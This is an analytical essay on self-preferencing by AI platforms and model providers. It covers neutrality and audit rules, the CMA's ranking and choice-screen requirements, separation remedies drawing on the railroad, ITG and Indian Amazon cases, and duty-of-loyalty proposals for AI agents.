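Decarolis and Li estimate that French advertisers got about ten times as much value from a site on Google's exchange as from one on a rival's. Suppose those values are $10 and $1, and 80 of 100 sites use Google's exchange. Advertisers then gain $820 in total. If ten sites switch to a rival because they get better data, the total falls to $730. Some advertisers may then stop buying, which would leave even the sites that switched with fewer customers.

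In the simulation of French news sites, the promise lowered the combined surplus of advertisers and publishers by 0.15%. A second measure that closed slightly over 0.3% of the gap in value for advertisers would have turned the loss into a gain. The simulated loss is tiny compared with a halving in the number of advertisers. Although payments between advertisers and publishers cancel out in the combined surplus, the mismatch suggests that something besides the promise may have hurt French sites.

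A rule for AI agents could fail in a similar way. If Google opened Android's functions to rival assistants but supermarkets' apps took orders only from Gemini, people who switched to a rival couldn't use it to order groceries through those apps.

### Four rules for model providers

For companies that rent out AI models, Besanson proposes a set of rules he calls Neutral Inference, inference being the running of a trained model:

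- **Service quality.** A provider may not give its own agents materially better service than similar API customers. It has to publish response times, error rates and usage limits.
- **Routing.** When an assistant chooses a tool, the provider records which tools were eligible, which one the assistant chose, and any commercial relationship that affected eligibility. It may not systematically choose its own tool over a better one.
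- **Terms.** Prices and conditions have to be fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory. A provider may not charge competitors more than other customers or punish customers for also using another provider.
- **Restricted models.** A provider that limits access to a model has to publish its reasons, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and set out the conditions for wider release.

The rule on service quality would allow differences due to abuse prevention, legal compliance or volume discounts. Besanson found that in April 2026 Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, already met the conditions for restricted models.

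The rule on terms compares the prices that different API customers pay, so it would miss one of the main complaints about Anthropic. Cursor and a hospital might pay the same price per token while Claude Code offers much more use for a flat fee. To catch a margin squeeze, an authority would also have to compare the API price with the price of the provider's own agent. Windsurf could have asked why it lost capacity when Cursor did not, but Anthropic could have replied that the two were not in a similar position because OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf.

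Besanson would apply the rules only where developers depend heavily on a provider that competes with them, cannot easily switch, and have evidence of discrimination. He thinks Google and OpenAI already qualify. This seems premature, because his test for discrimination requires a measured service gap above 0.1 on his scale, and he reports no such measurement. He relies on calculated gaps, but his formula gives Google at most 0.084. He also suggests tolerating gaps of up to 0.10 or 0.15, which would make Google's gap lawful.

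### Britain's ranking rule and choice screen

In October 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to write rules for it. On 17 June 2026 the CMA imposed a fair ranking rule. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* explain that Google must rank its own products by the same criteria as equivalent outside content, such as relevance and quality. The rule covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, which the European Commission's July decision on search ranking left out. It does not cover advertisements or the design of Google's special features. Google may fill a box of flights with only its own material, but it must position the box by the same criteria it applies to other results. The CMA's *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) gives Google until 17 December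 2026 to comply.

The CMA also wants people to be able to choose an AI assistant as their default search service. In September, the CMA (2026) proposed that Google offer a choice of services when someone first uses an Android phone or opens Chrome, then ask again every year. The choices could include assistants that met technical and security criteria.

The rules for filling a choice screen matter because it has limited room. EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026) reports that if more than 12 services qualified, the five most popular would always appear and a random draw would fill the other seven places. Users could open a longer list to see the rest. If *N* services qualify, each one outside the top five has a 7/(*N* − 5) chance of appearing on a given screen. With 20 services, the sixth most popular would appear 47% of the time,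 while the fifth would always appear.

DuckDuckGo, a small search engine, objected to the plan to measure popularity for the first six months by downloads from Google Play. People download AI apps for many purposes besides search, so the measure could push search engines out of the top five. DuckDuckGo said its selection rate in France tripled once it reached the top five. Google argued that assistants fall outside its designation in search, would displace rival search engines and would send less traffic to publishers. Measuring popularity by searches instead of downloads would reduce the risk to small search engines without excluding assistants.

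OpenAI supported the plan but objected to letting Google decide which competitors qualify. Commenting on an earlier draft in March, OpenAI had warned that the criteria were built around traditional search and might exclude chatbots. The September proposal would have Google assess applicants every six months and report its decisions to the CMA. Google would have the same conflict of interest as it does when certifying assistants on Android.

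In March, the Knight Georgetown Institute (KGI, 2026) criticised the CMA's wider package for not addressing Google's payments to be the default on other companies' browsers and devices. Wraight (2026), in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*, reported on 5 November that the CMA was still analysing the replies and expected to decide by the end of the year.

### Sharing search data

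Article 6(11) of the DMA requires Google to give competing search engines data on what people search for, which results they see and which they click. Google must offer this data on fair and non-discriminatory terms and anonymise any personal data. The European Commission set out how Google must do this in the second of its decisions of 16 July 2026, which Google is also challenging in court.

This data is most useful for unusual questions. If 5,000 people a month ask Google a question and 50 ask a rival, the rival needs more than eight years to collect as many clicks as Google does in a month. But unusual questions are the most likely to identify the person who asked, for example someone in a small village searching for a rare disease. Stronger anonymisation protects that person but makes the data less useful to rivals.

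Makers of AI assistants can claim the data only if their products count as search engines. The duty also doesn't cover records of what people ask Gemini to do on their phones, or of where rival assistants fail. If the French advertising study is right, better data may achieve little while Google remains the default.

### The American Innovation and Choice Online Act

Senators Amy Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley introduced the American Innovation and Choice Online Act in 2021. It would have forbidden the largest platforms to favour their own products in ways that materially harmed competition. It would also have limited their ability to deny rivals access to platform functions, or to use business customers' private data to compete with those customers. Its definition of an online platform included digital assistants. The bill would have removed the need to show that a host sacrificed profit to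 harm a rival agent, which is a major obstacle under current American law. Platforms could have defended conduct that was necessary to protect privacy or security, or to keep a core service working.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 16 to 6 in January 2022, but the full Senate never voted on it. Klobuchar and Grassley reintroduced it in 2023, again without success. A narrower bill, the Open App Markets Act, returned to the Senate in 2025. It would bar large app stores from unreasonably ranking their own apps first, and would give outside developers access to phone functions on terms equivalent to those the store owner's apps receive. This could directly benefit an AI assistant that is denied such access.

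### What an audit can find

Besanson recommends grouping requests by region, price plan and volume of use in matched tests of a model provider's own product against its API, so that ordinary commercial differences don't look like discrimination. The auditor also has to decide which differences to remove. Giving both products the same hidden instructions makes the comparison fairer, but giving them the same tools could erase the advantage the auditor is trying to detect.

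Published response times can hide delays that matter to an agent. Providers often report the time within which 95% of replies arrive. A provider could delay 4% of a rival's requests without changing that figure. If the rival's coding agent needs 50 replies to finish a job, the chance of at least one delay is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87%. Besanson would also require providers to report the 99% figure, which would expose this delay. A delay to 0.9% of requests could still go undetected and would affect 36% of such jobs.

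For rankings, Haupt proposes that the platform log every candidate it considered, along with the candidate's owner, its predicted outcomes and what the user did. The platform would also measure how closely each feature is tied to ownership. A feature tied too closely to ownership could help predict success but could not directly affect the ranking. To check the predictions, the platform would randomise the ranking for a small share of traffic, perhaps 0.01%. Haupt applies the same method to an AI agent's choice of which shops to visit and what to put in the basket.

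Such a small share is enough only for very large services. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

random trials for each product. For rates of 12% and 10%, that is about 3,800 each, or roughly 77 million requests in total if the platform randomises 0.01% of them. A service with 100,000 hotel requests a day would need about two years, by which time both agents would probably have changed. Randomising 1% of requests would take about a week, but more users would get a worse result.

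Averages in routing statistics can also hide bias. The host that diverted two-airline trips could truthfully publish that its agent handled 70% of requests and had the higher success rate. Figures for each kind of trip would show the problem, provided the host did not choose the categories. A provider could also recognise an auditor's account and treat it well, or give rivals a version of a model that costs less to run and answers just as quickly but makes more mistakes. Auditors can make such evasion harder by using the traffic of real customers who agree to take part.

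The British ranking rule relies mainly on Google's own reports. The CMA's *Notice under Section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2026) requires a Google officer to explain how the company has complied, with supporting data and internal documents. The first report is due on 17 January 2027. Google must describe the method and results of any audits, but the notice does not require it to commission one. The public will see only a summary or a version without confidential material.

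Google also has to explain significant changes to its ranking criteria, but not the signals it uses to score pages. It may withhold information that would help people manipulate results. It may also withhold information that would significantly harm its business, but then it has to tell the CMA. If 50 publishers comment on a change within 30 business days, Google has to pass their feedback to the CMA. That threshold may suit the web, but a dozen companies with competing AI travel agents could not reach it. They would have to rely on Google's regular reports or complain to the CMA themselves.

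### Objections from ICLE and ITIF

The research groups ICLE and ITIF both oppose broad rules of this kind. ICLE argues that self-preferencing often benefits users. For example, a search engine that shows its own map beside a list of restaurants saves them a step. Haupt's definition would allow this if the map did better than the alternatives, and the British rule leaves the design of the map to Google. The objection is stronger for new products, which have no record to use in predicting their success. The CMA allows Google up to six months to test a new feature before the feature has to meet the equal-criteria rule. That protects experiments, but six months is a long head start in a market where companies replace their models several times a year.

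ITIF mainly worries that a company will invest less if competitors share the benefits. In February, Google's *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026) likewise warned that some of the rules would harm its ability to "innovate and invest in the UK". Besanson accepts part of this argument. He shows that some unequal treatment is better than none if investment depends on the profits from integration. He can't derive the right amount, and his range of 0.10 to 0.15 is a suggestion.

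The benefits of neutrality are just as uncertain. Besanson estimates that discrimination by model providers causes an annual loss of $35 billion to $95 billion, but he based the loss per user on his own judgment. His central estimate for Google is $45 billion, but his inputs, 5 billion users at about $12 each, give $60 billion. Neither side has good evidence of how large these effects are for AI agents.

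Both groups also object to regulators making decisions about product design, as the CMA clearly did when it specified a choice screen with 12 places and yearly prompts. The fair ranking rule is less prescriptive because Google may depart from the CMA's interpretation if it can show that it complies another way. Regulators have reason to prefer detailed rules, since companies can satisfy a general order on paper while defeating its purpose, as Apple did with its fee on outside links. But detailed rules become outdated quickly. The CMA published its first choice-screen proposal in January 2026 and revised it in September because so many people had begun using AI assistants for search.

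## Separating the platform from the agents on it

A host bound by a neutrality rule still earns more when users pick its own agent, so it has a reason to break the rule. Role separation is meant to remove that reason by barring the platform's operator from competing on it, or by requiring the operator to compete only through a unit kept separate from the platform.

### From information barriers to divestiture

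Suppose a phone company runs an operating system and also offers a travel-booking agent. The mildest form of separation is an information barrier, which stops the agent's engineers from seeing what the operating system records about rival agents. Amazon's promise not to use sellers' private data is a barrier of this kind. With this barrier in place, the phone company could still show its own agent first and let only that agent run in the background.

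A regulator could also make the company move the agent into a separate subsidiary with its own managers and accounts. The subsidiary would have to buy access to the platform on written terms, which outsiders could compare with the terms rivals get. But a high fee paid by the subsidiary would only move money within the group, as an equal fee on WhatsApp would have done for Meta.

Under a ban on competing in its own marketplace, the company could offer its booking agent on other companies' phones but not on its own, so it would have no agent there to favour. It might still want to hinder rival agents on its phones, because they would lose users and data that would help them compete with its agent elsewhere. Divestiture, in which the company sells the agent business to new owners, would remove that motive too.

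| Form | Ordering | Access | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information barrier | Remains | Remains | Removed, if the barrier holds |
| Separate subsidiary | Remains | Remains, but the terms are easier to check | Remains, unless a barrier is added |
| Ban on competing in one's own marketplace | Removed | Mostly removed | Mostly removed |
| Divestiture | Removed | Removed | Removed |

The table covers only favours to a company's own agent. Franck and Peitz (2026) point out in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* that a platform may also gain by directing customers to whichever outside company brings it the highest return, so a host with no agent of its own could still favour a partner's. Their companion paper, *Recommendation Power* (2026), lists fifteen objectives besides giving independent advice that can shape what a platform recommends, and separation deals with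 only some of them.

### ITG's secret trading desk

The American stockbroker ITG promised its customers a strict form of separation and broke the promise. ITG ran POSIT, a dark pool, which is a private trading venue that hides orders until they are executed. Large investors use dark pools so that nobody can trade ahead of them. ITG called itself an agency-only broker, meaning it traded for customers and never for itself.

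From April 2010 to July 2011, ITG nevertheless ran its own trading desk, called Project Omega. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the desk received live information about customers' orders and used it to choose its trades. It traded about 1.3 billion shares, including about 262 million with POSIT subscribers who did not know that ITG was on the other side. ITG also used its control over how the venue worked to make sure that some subscribers' orders ran on settings that let the desk earn more from them.

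ITG admitted wrongdoing in August 2015 and paid $20.3 million, about ten times the $2.1 million the desk had made. Leaving aside the damage to its reputation, a payment of that size makes such a desk unprofitable only if the chance of getting caught is above about 10%. The settlement also came four years after the desk had closed. The SEC had good records because American brokers must keep details of their customers' orders. A company that hosts AI agents may have no record of which engineers looked at a rival's failures.

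A ban on owning an agent would be easier to enforce than ITG's promise was, because an AI agent needs customers, while a trading desk can make money without anyone knowing it exists. But the misuse of information would carry over to AI, since a model provider's agent team could read a competitor's prompts as secretly as Project Omega read orders.

### Lina Khan's argument

The best-known case for separation is *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019) by the legal scholar Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission. Khan argues that rules on conduct are too hard for authorities to enforce. The company knows far more about its own systems than the authority does, and American antitrust agencies exist to bring cases rather than supervise businesses. Comcast, for example, broke conditions that regulators had attached to its merger with NBCUniversal. Separation removes the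 conflict of interest in advance, so in Khan's view it does not need "constant monitoring".

Her oldest example is the American railroads. By 1900 six companies owned 90% of the country's anthracite, a hard coal, and railroads controlled both the mines and the tracks. Independent mine operators complained that the railroads would not give them enough wagons. Congress had already outlawed discrimination by railroads, but the discrimination continued, so in 1906 Congress barred railroads from carrying goods they had produced or had an interest in.

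The Supreme Court soon narrowed the ban by allowing a railroad to carry coal from a genuinely separate company in which it held shares. In 1915 it ruled that a railroad and a coal company were not dealing at arm's length. The railroad's vice president was also the coal company's president, the two companies shared directors and an office building, and the railroad dictated the terms of their contract. In 1920 the court ordered a railroad and a coal company with the same holding company to separate, and recognised that exclusive contracts could achieve what the law forbade railroads to do through ownership.

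This history supports Khan's point about motive better than her point about monitoring. A rule against discrimination had failed while the railroads owned the mines, but the government then spent more than a decade in court over what separation meant. Even then, some observers doubted that separation had worked, because railroads still dominated the coal business. Khan notes that these observers partly blamed J.P. Morgan and other large banks, which controlled interests in several of the companies.

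Banking law has a similar problem of definition. In 1956 Congress told companies that controlled two or more banks to give up their other businesses within two years. It made an exception for activities "closely related" to banking and left the Federal Reserve to decide which activities qualified. An authority separating an operating system from the agents on it would have to make many such decisions. A program that books flights is clearly an agent, but a voice command that turns on a phone's torch could reasonably be considered part of the operating system.

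Advocates of separation usually compare the platform to an umpire who also owns one of the teams. Colangelo (2022) replies in *Antitrust Unchained*, an ICLE paper, that combining two stages of a business often helps competition by making the business more efficient, and that competition law can already punish a dominant company for excluding rivals through discrimination. The reply is stronger in Europe, where Google lost the shopping case, than in the United States, where a rival usually has to show much more than unequal treatment.

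### India's rules of 2018

India tried something close to a ban on selling in one's own marketplace. It already prevented most foreign-owned online retailers from selling their own stock to consumers, but allowed them to run marketplaces for other sellers. Amazon relied heavily on sellers it had close ties to. The largest, Cloudtail, belonged to a joint venture in which Amazon held 49%.

In December 2018 the Indian government announced that, from 1 February 2019, a foreign-owned marketplace could not carry the goods of any firm in which it or its group companies held shares. The rules also covered any seller that bought more than a quarter of its stock from the marketplace's group, since the marketplace would in effect control the seller's stock.

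Cloudtail's products disappeared from Amazon's Indian site when the rules took effect but returned within days. Amazon had cut its stake in Cloudtail's parent, a joint venture, to 24%. India's investment rules generally counted two companies as one group if one controlled at least 26% of the votes in the other. The smaller stake put the joint venture outside Amazon's group, so Cloudtail could sell on the site again.

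In 2021 Reuters reported, based on internal Amazon documents, that about 35 of the more than 400,000 sellers on Amazon's Indian site had made around two-thirds of its sales in early 2019. More than half of those sales came from Cloudtail and another seller, and Amazon had an indirect stake in both. Amazon and its partner wound up the Cloudtail business in 2022. In 2024, investigators working for India's competition authority concluded that Amazon and Flipkart, a competing marketplace owned by Walmart, had favoured selected sellers. Both companies had denied doing so.

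India's experience is a poor guide to how separation affects prices or new products, because the government restricted discounts and exclusive deals at the same time. It also wanted to protect small shopkeepers from foreign competition, and Indian-owned retailers did not have to follow the same rules. But the Indian case does show that a company can comply with an ownership limit by keeping its stake just below the threshold. Large technology companies often hold minority stakes in AI model developers, so a ban that applied only above 26% could leave many of those relationships untouched, however much influence the stakes gave them.

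### What a full ban can cost buyers

Even a ban that worked could leave buyers worse off. In *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?*, Hagiu, Teh and Wright (2022) model a platform that sells its own products beside those of outside sellers. They find that banning this can harm consumers even when the platform copies outsiders' products and steers buyers towards its own.

Competition from the platform's own product limits what outside sellers can charge. If the law bans the platform from selling that product alongside theirs, it has to choose between running a marketplace and being an ordinary shop. If it keeps the marketplace, the outside sellers can raise their prices because they no longer compete with it, and if it becomes a shop, it stops carrying their products.

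A simplified example shows the trade-off. Suppose an ordinary desk lamp is worth €20 to a buyer, and an inventor has designed a better one worth €25. Each costs €10 to make, and the platform charges outside sellers a commission of €3 per lamp. Nobody else sells lamps.

If the platform can't sell lamps, the inventor can charge the full €25 and keep €12 after paying €10 to make the lamp and €3 in commission. The buyer pays as much as the lamp is worth to them, so they gain nothing from the purchase.

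If the platform offers the ordinary lamp, it will cut the price as far as €13, where it earns the same €3 as it would in commission on the inventor's lamp. At that price, the ordinary lamp is worth €7 more to buyers than they pay, so the inventor has to match that €7 and can charge only €18.

| What the platform may do | Buyer's gain | Inventor's profit | Platform's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the marketplace but not sell lamps | €0 | €12 | €3 |
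| Sell its own lamp, without copying or steering | €7 | €5 | €3 |
| Sell its own lamp and hide the inventor's | €0 | €0 | €10 |
| Sell a copy of the inventor's lamp | €12 | €0 | €3 |

Copying looks best for the buyer only if the inventor has already designed the lamp. If design costs €4 per lamp sold, an inventor who expects the platform to copy the lamp will not design it. The platform then sells the ordinary lamp for €20 and the buyer gains nothing. Steering buyers away from the better lamp by hiding it also discourages the inventor. Forbidding copying and steering while letting the platform sell its own lamp preserves price competition and the reason to invent. In the cases they consider most realistic, Hagiu and colleagues also prefer targeted limits to a full ban on the platform selling its own products.

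A platform forced to choose might also become a shop that sells only the ordinary lamp, at €20. It would earn €10 per lamp instead of €3, and the result for everyone would be the same as if it had hidden the inventor's lamp. A ban meant to help outside sellers could therefore remove them from the site.

The example depends heavily on the lack of other sellers. If several outsiders offered ordinary lamps for €13, the inventor could charge only €18 even under a ban, so the ban would not hurt buyers. The example also assumes that the commission stays at €3, perhaps because a higher one would drive sellers to their own websites. If the platform could charge a €10 commission, it would not sell its own lamp for less than €20. The inventor could then charge €25, so letting the platform compete would not help buyers.

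The commission also matters in other models. In a model by Etro, an economist who was consulting for Amazon, marketplaces that sell their own products charge a lower commission than those that do not, and benefit consumers, if buyers of the platform's own products are less sensitive to price than buyers of outsiders' products. If buyers of the platform's own products are more sensitive, the commission is higher and consumers lose. *Hybrid Platform Competition* (Li, Li and Luo, 2026) studies competing platforms and finds that they add their own products mainly to attract buyers rather than to displace sellers.

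The disagreement with Khan is largely about enforcement. In the lamp example, targeted limits do better than a ban because the platform obeys them. If an authority can't tell whether a platform is steering, the realistic alternative to a ban may be the table's third row rather than its second. Google's auction for places in its shopping box suggests this risk is serious. For AI agents, the answer probably differs between platforms, because a phone's app store already has several good assistants to compete on price, while a specialised tool may have only one rival.

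### Splitting a model provider from its agent

Thousands of outside developers rely on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI has been buying companies that make applications for coding, personal finance and health, according to Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. The most obvious place to divide such a company is at the API, separating its models from its agents.

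Separating the platform from the agents on it would divide the process developers now use to train models. To teach a model to repair software, a developer can give it a broken program and tools, let it try the repair many times, and adjust it so that the sequences of steps that worked become more likely. The tools might let the model search files, edit them and run tests. The model learns to use those particular tools as well as to program. The developer can then turn the finished agent's new failures into further training tasks.

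After a split, the model company would still need tools and practice tasks to train its model, so it would go on building much of an agent. A regulator would have to decide when that internal software became a forbidden product. The agent company would see where the model failed for customers but could not retrain it. It could report the failures to the model company under a contract, though an exclusive contract would restore much of the old arrangement. If every agent maker could report failures on the same terms, the model might become better at working with all of their products.

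FitzGerald's *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* (2026) describes a working example of separation. Users of the agent OpenClaw can switch its model from Claude to ChatGPT or DeepSeek with a one-line command. This shows that a useful agent doesn't have to come from the company that trained its model. It is weaker evidence about what would be lost in a split, because the companies that trained those models also built agents, and OpenClaw may benefit from what they learned.

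The effects of separation depend heavily on its form. Suppose a provider earns $6 billion a year from its own agent and $4 billion from selling API access, and a new law bans it from doing both. It would probably keep the agent and close the API, leaving rival agents without the model they depend on. Divesting the agent avoids this because the API business continues and the agent gets a new owner. But divestiture could bring back the double margin, and the model company would lose some of the income that helped justify the cost of training.

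An information barrier would interfere least with training. It could stop a provider's agent team from seeing rivals' prompts while letting that team work closely with the people who train the model. Training data is the difficult part, because if the provider trains on failures from a rival's agent, the resulting model may improve the provider's own agent even if nobody on the agent team has read the rival's prompts.

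On a phone, separation would be technically simpler. Google could keep Android and sell Gemini's assistant app, or offer the app only on other companies' phones. Somebody would still have to decide which assistant the home button opens. If Google sold that position to the highest bidder, a rich company could buy the advantage that Gemini has now, so separation would also need a rule about defaults.

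The timing of a separation also affects its cost. Before 1906, several states had encouraged railroads to buy coal mines, and the railroads had invested heavily in them. Congress exempted timber because some railroads had been built only to carry it and might otherwise have gone bankrupt. AI companies are building businesses that would be similarly expensive to separate. But a regulator that acts early knows less about which conflicts will matter and may divide a company along a line that the technology soon makes irrelevant.

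### Proposals for AI agents

American lawmakers have considered a general separation rule. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in 2021, would have barred the largest platforms from owning businesses that gave them a conflict of interest, including businesses that sold the platforms' own products on them. The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill, but the full House never voted on it.

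Courts have also been reluctant to break up technology companies. Two federal judges found that Google held illegal monopolies, one in search and the other in advertising technology, but neither ordered a breakup (Hendrix, 2026, *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*). A court would probably be even less willing to divide a company over AI agents, where nobody has yet proved an illegal monopoly.

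In November 2026, the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, published *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, which warns that AI agents could concentrate economic and political power in a few companies. The report's diagnosis, as Colville (2026) summarises it in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, is close to the Autorité's: Google, Microsoft and Meta can distribute their agents through products people already use. An accompanying chart lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products around their assistants, and marks which ones steer people to the company's own services or share data with them.

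The chart is a good guide to where self-preferencing could happen, but the number of products is weak evidence of how much it affects users' choices. Colville accepts that the danger is smaller if people can easily change agents. An agent that has spent years learning someone's habits will be harder to leave than a chatbot, so switching may not stay as easy as it is now.

The Open Markets Institute's other proposals combine separation with conduct rules. In 2024 it called for structural separation where necessary. The institute's *AI and Market Concentration* asks governments to regulate cloud computing as a public utility, with fair and non-discriminatory access. A report by the institute's senior fellow Sally Hubbard, described in *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, recommends audits and rules to stop dominant companies from using infrastructure or distribution to exclude rivals. It also proposes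 that an AI agent doing the work of a human agent, such as a lawyer or an estate agent, should owe its user the same legal duties as the human would.

*AI Neutrality* (2026), a report published by Vanderbilt University, describes model providers as platforms with inherent conflicts of interest. It recommends a neutrality requirement when they serve outside companies, rather than a breakup. It takes this requirement from net neutrality, under which an internet provider may not favour some websites' traffic over others'.

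A duty of loyalty is another option that leaves ownership unchanged. *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), would apply the duty both to the company that trains a model and to the company that offers the agent. Either could bias the result, since the model might be biased toward its maker's tools, or the agent's developer might tell it to recommend a business partner. The brief describes the duty as most important in areas such as finance and health care.

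Suppose an assistant finds the same hotel room for $195 on one site and $210 on another, and the more expensive site pays the assistant's maker a $12 commission. A loyal assistant would book the cheaper room. It would also have to use a rival's booking tool when that tool served the user better than its maker's own. A duty of loyalty could therefore limit self-preferencing in ordering, though a court would still have to decide which tool was better. The duty would do much less about access, because it governs how an agent treats its user. Even if Gemini were loyal to its users, Google could still deny a rival assistant access to the chip that listens for an assistant's name.

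Kapoor and colleagues go further and propose agents that act only for the user. They distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, from a go-between that deals with both sides and can profit from each. If a traveller and a hotel each had their own representative, the two agents could negotiate directly, leaving a platform with less power to set the terms. Some service would still have to help them find each other, but an agent could check that service for bias and switch to another more easily than a person could.

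Such agents would need access to the platforms people already use, so Kapoor and colleagues also call for open technical standards and for regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors. An agent that refuses commissions and advertising would also have to charge its users or find public funding, while competing with assistants that platforms can give away free.
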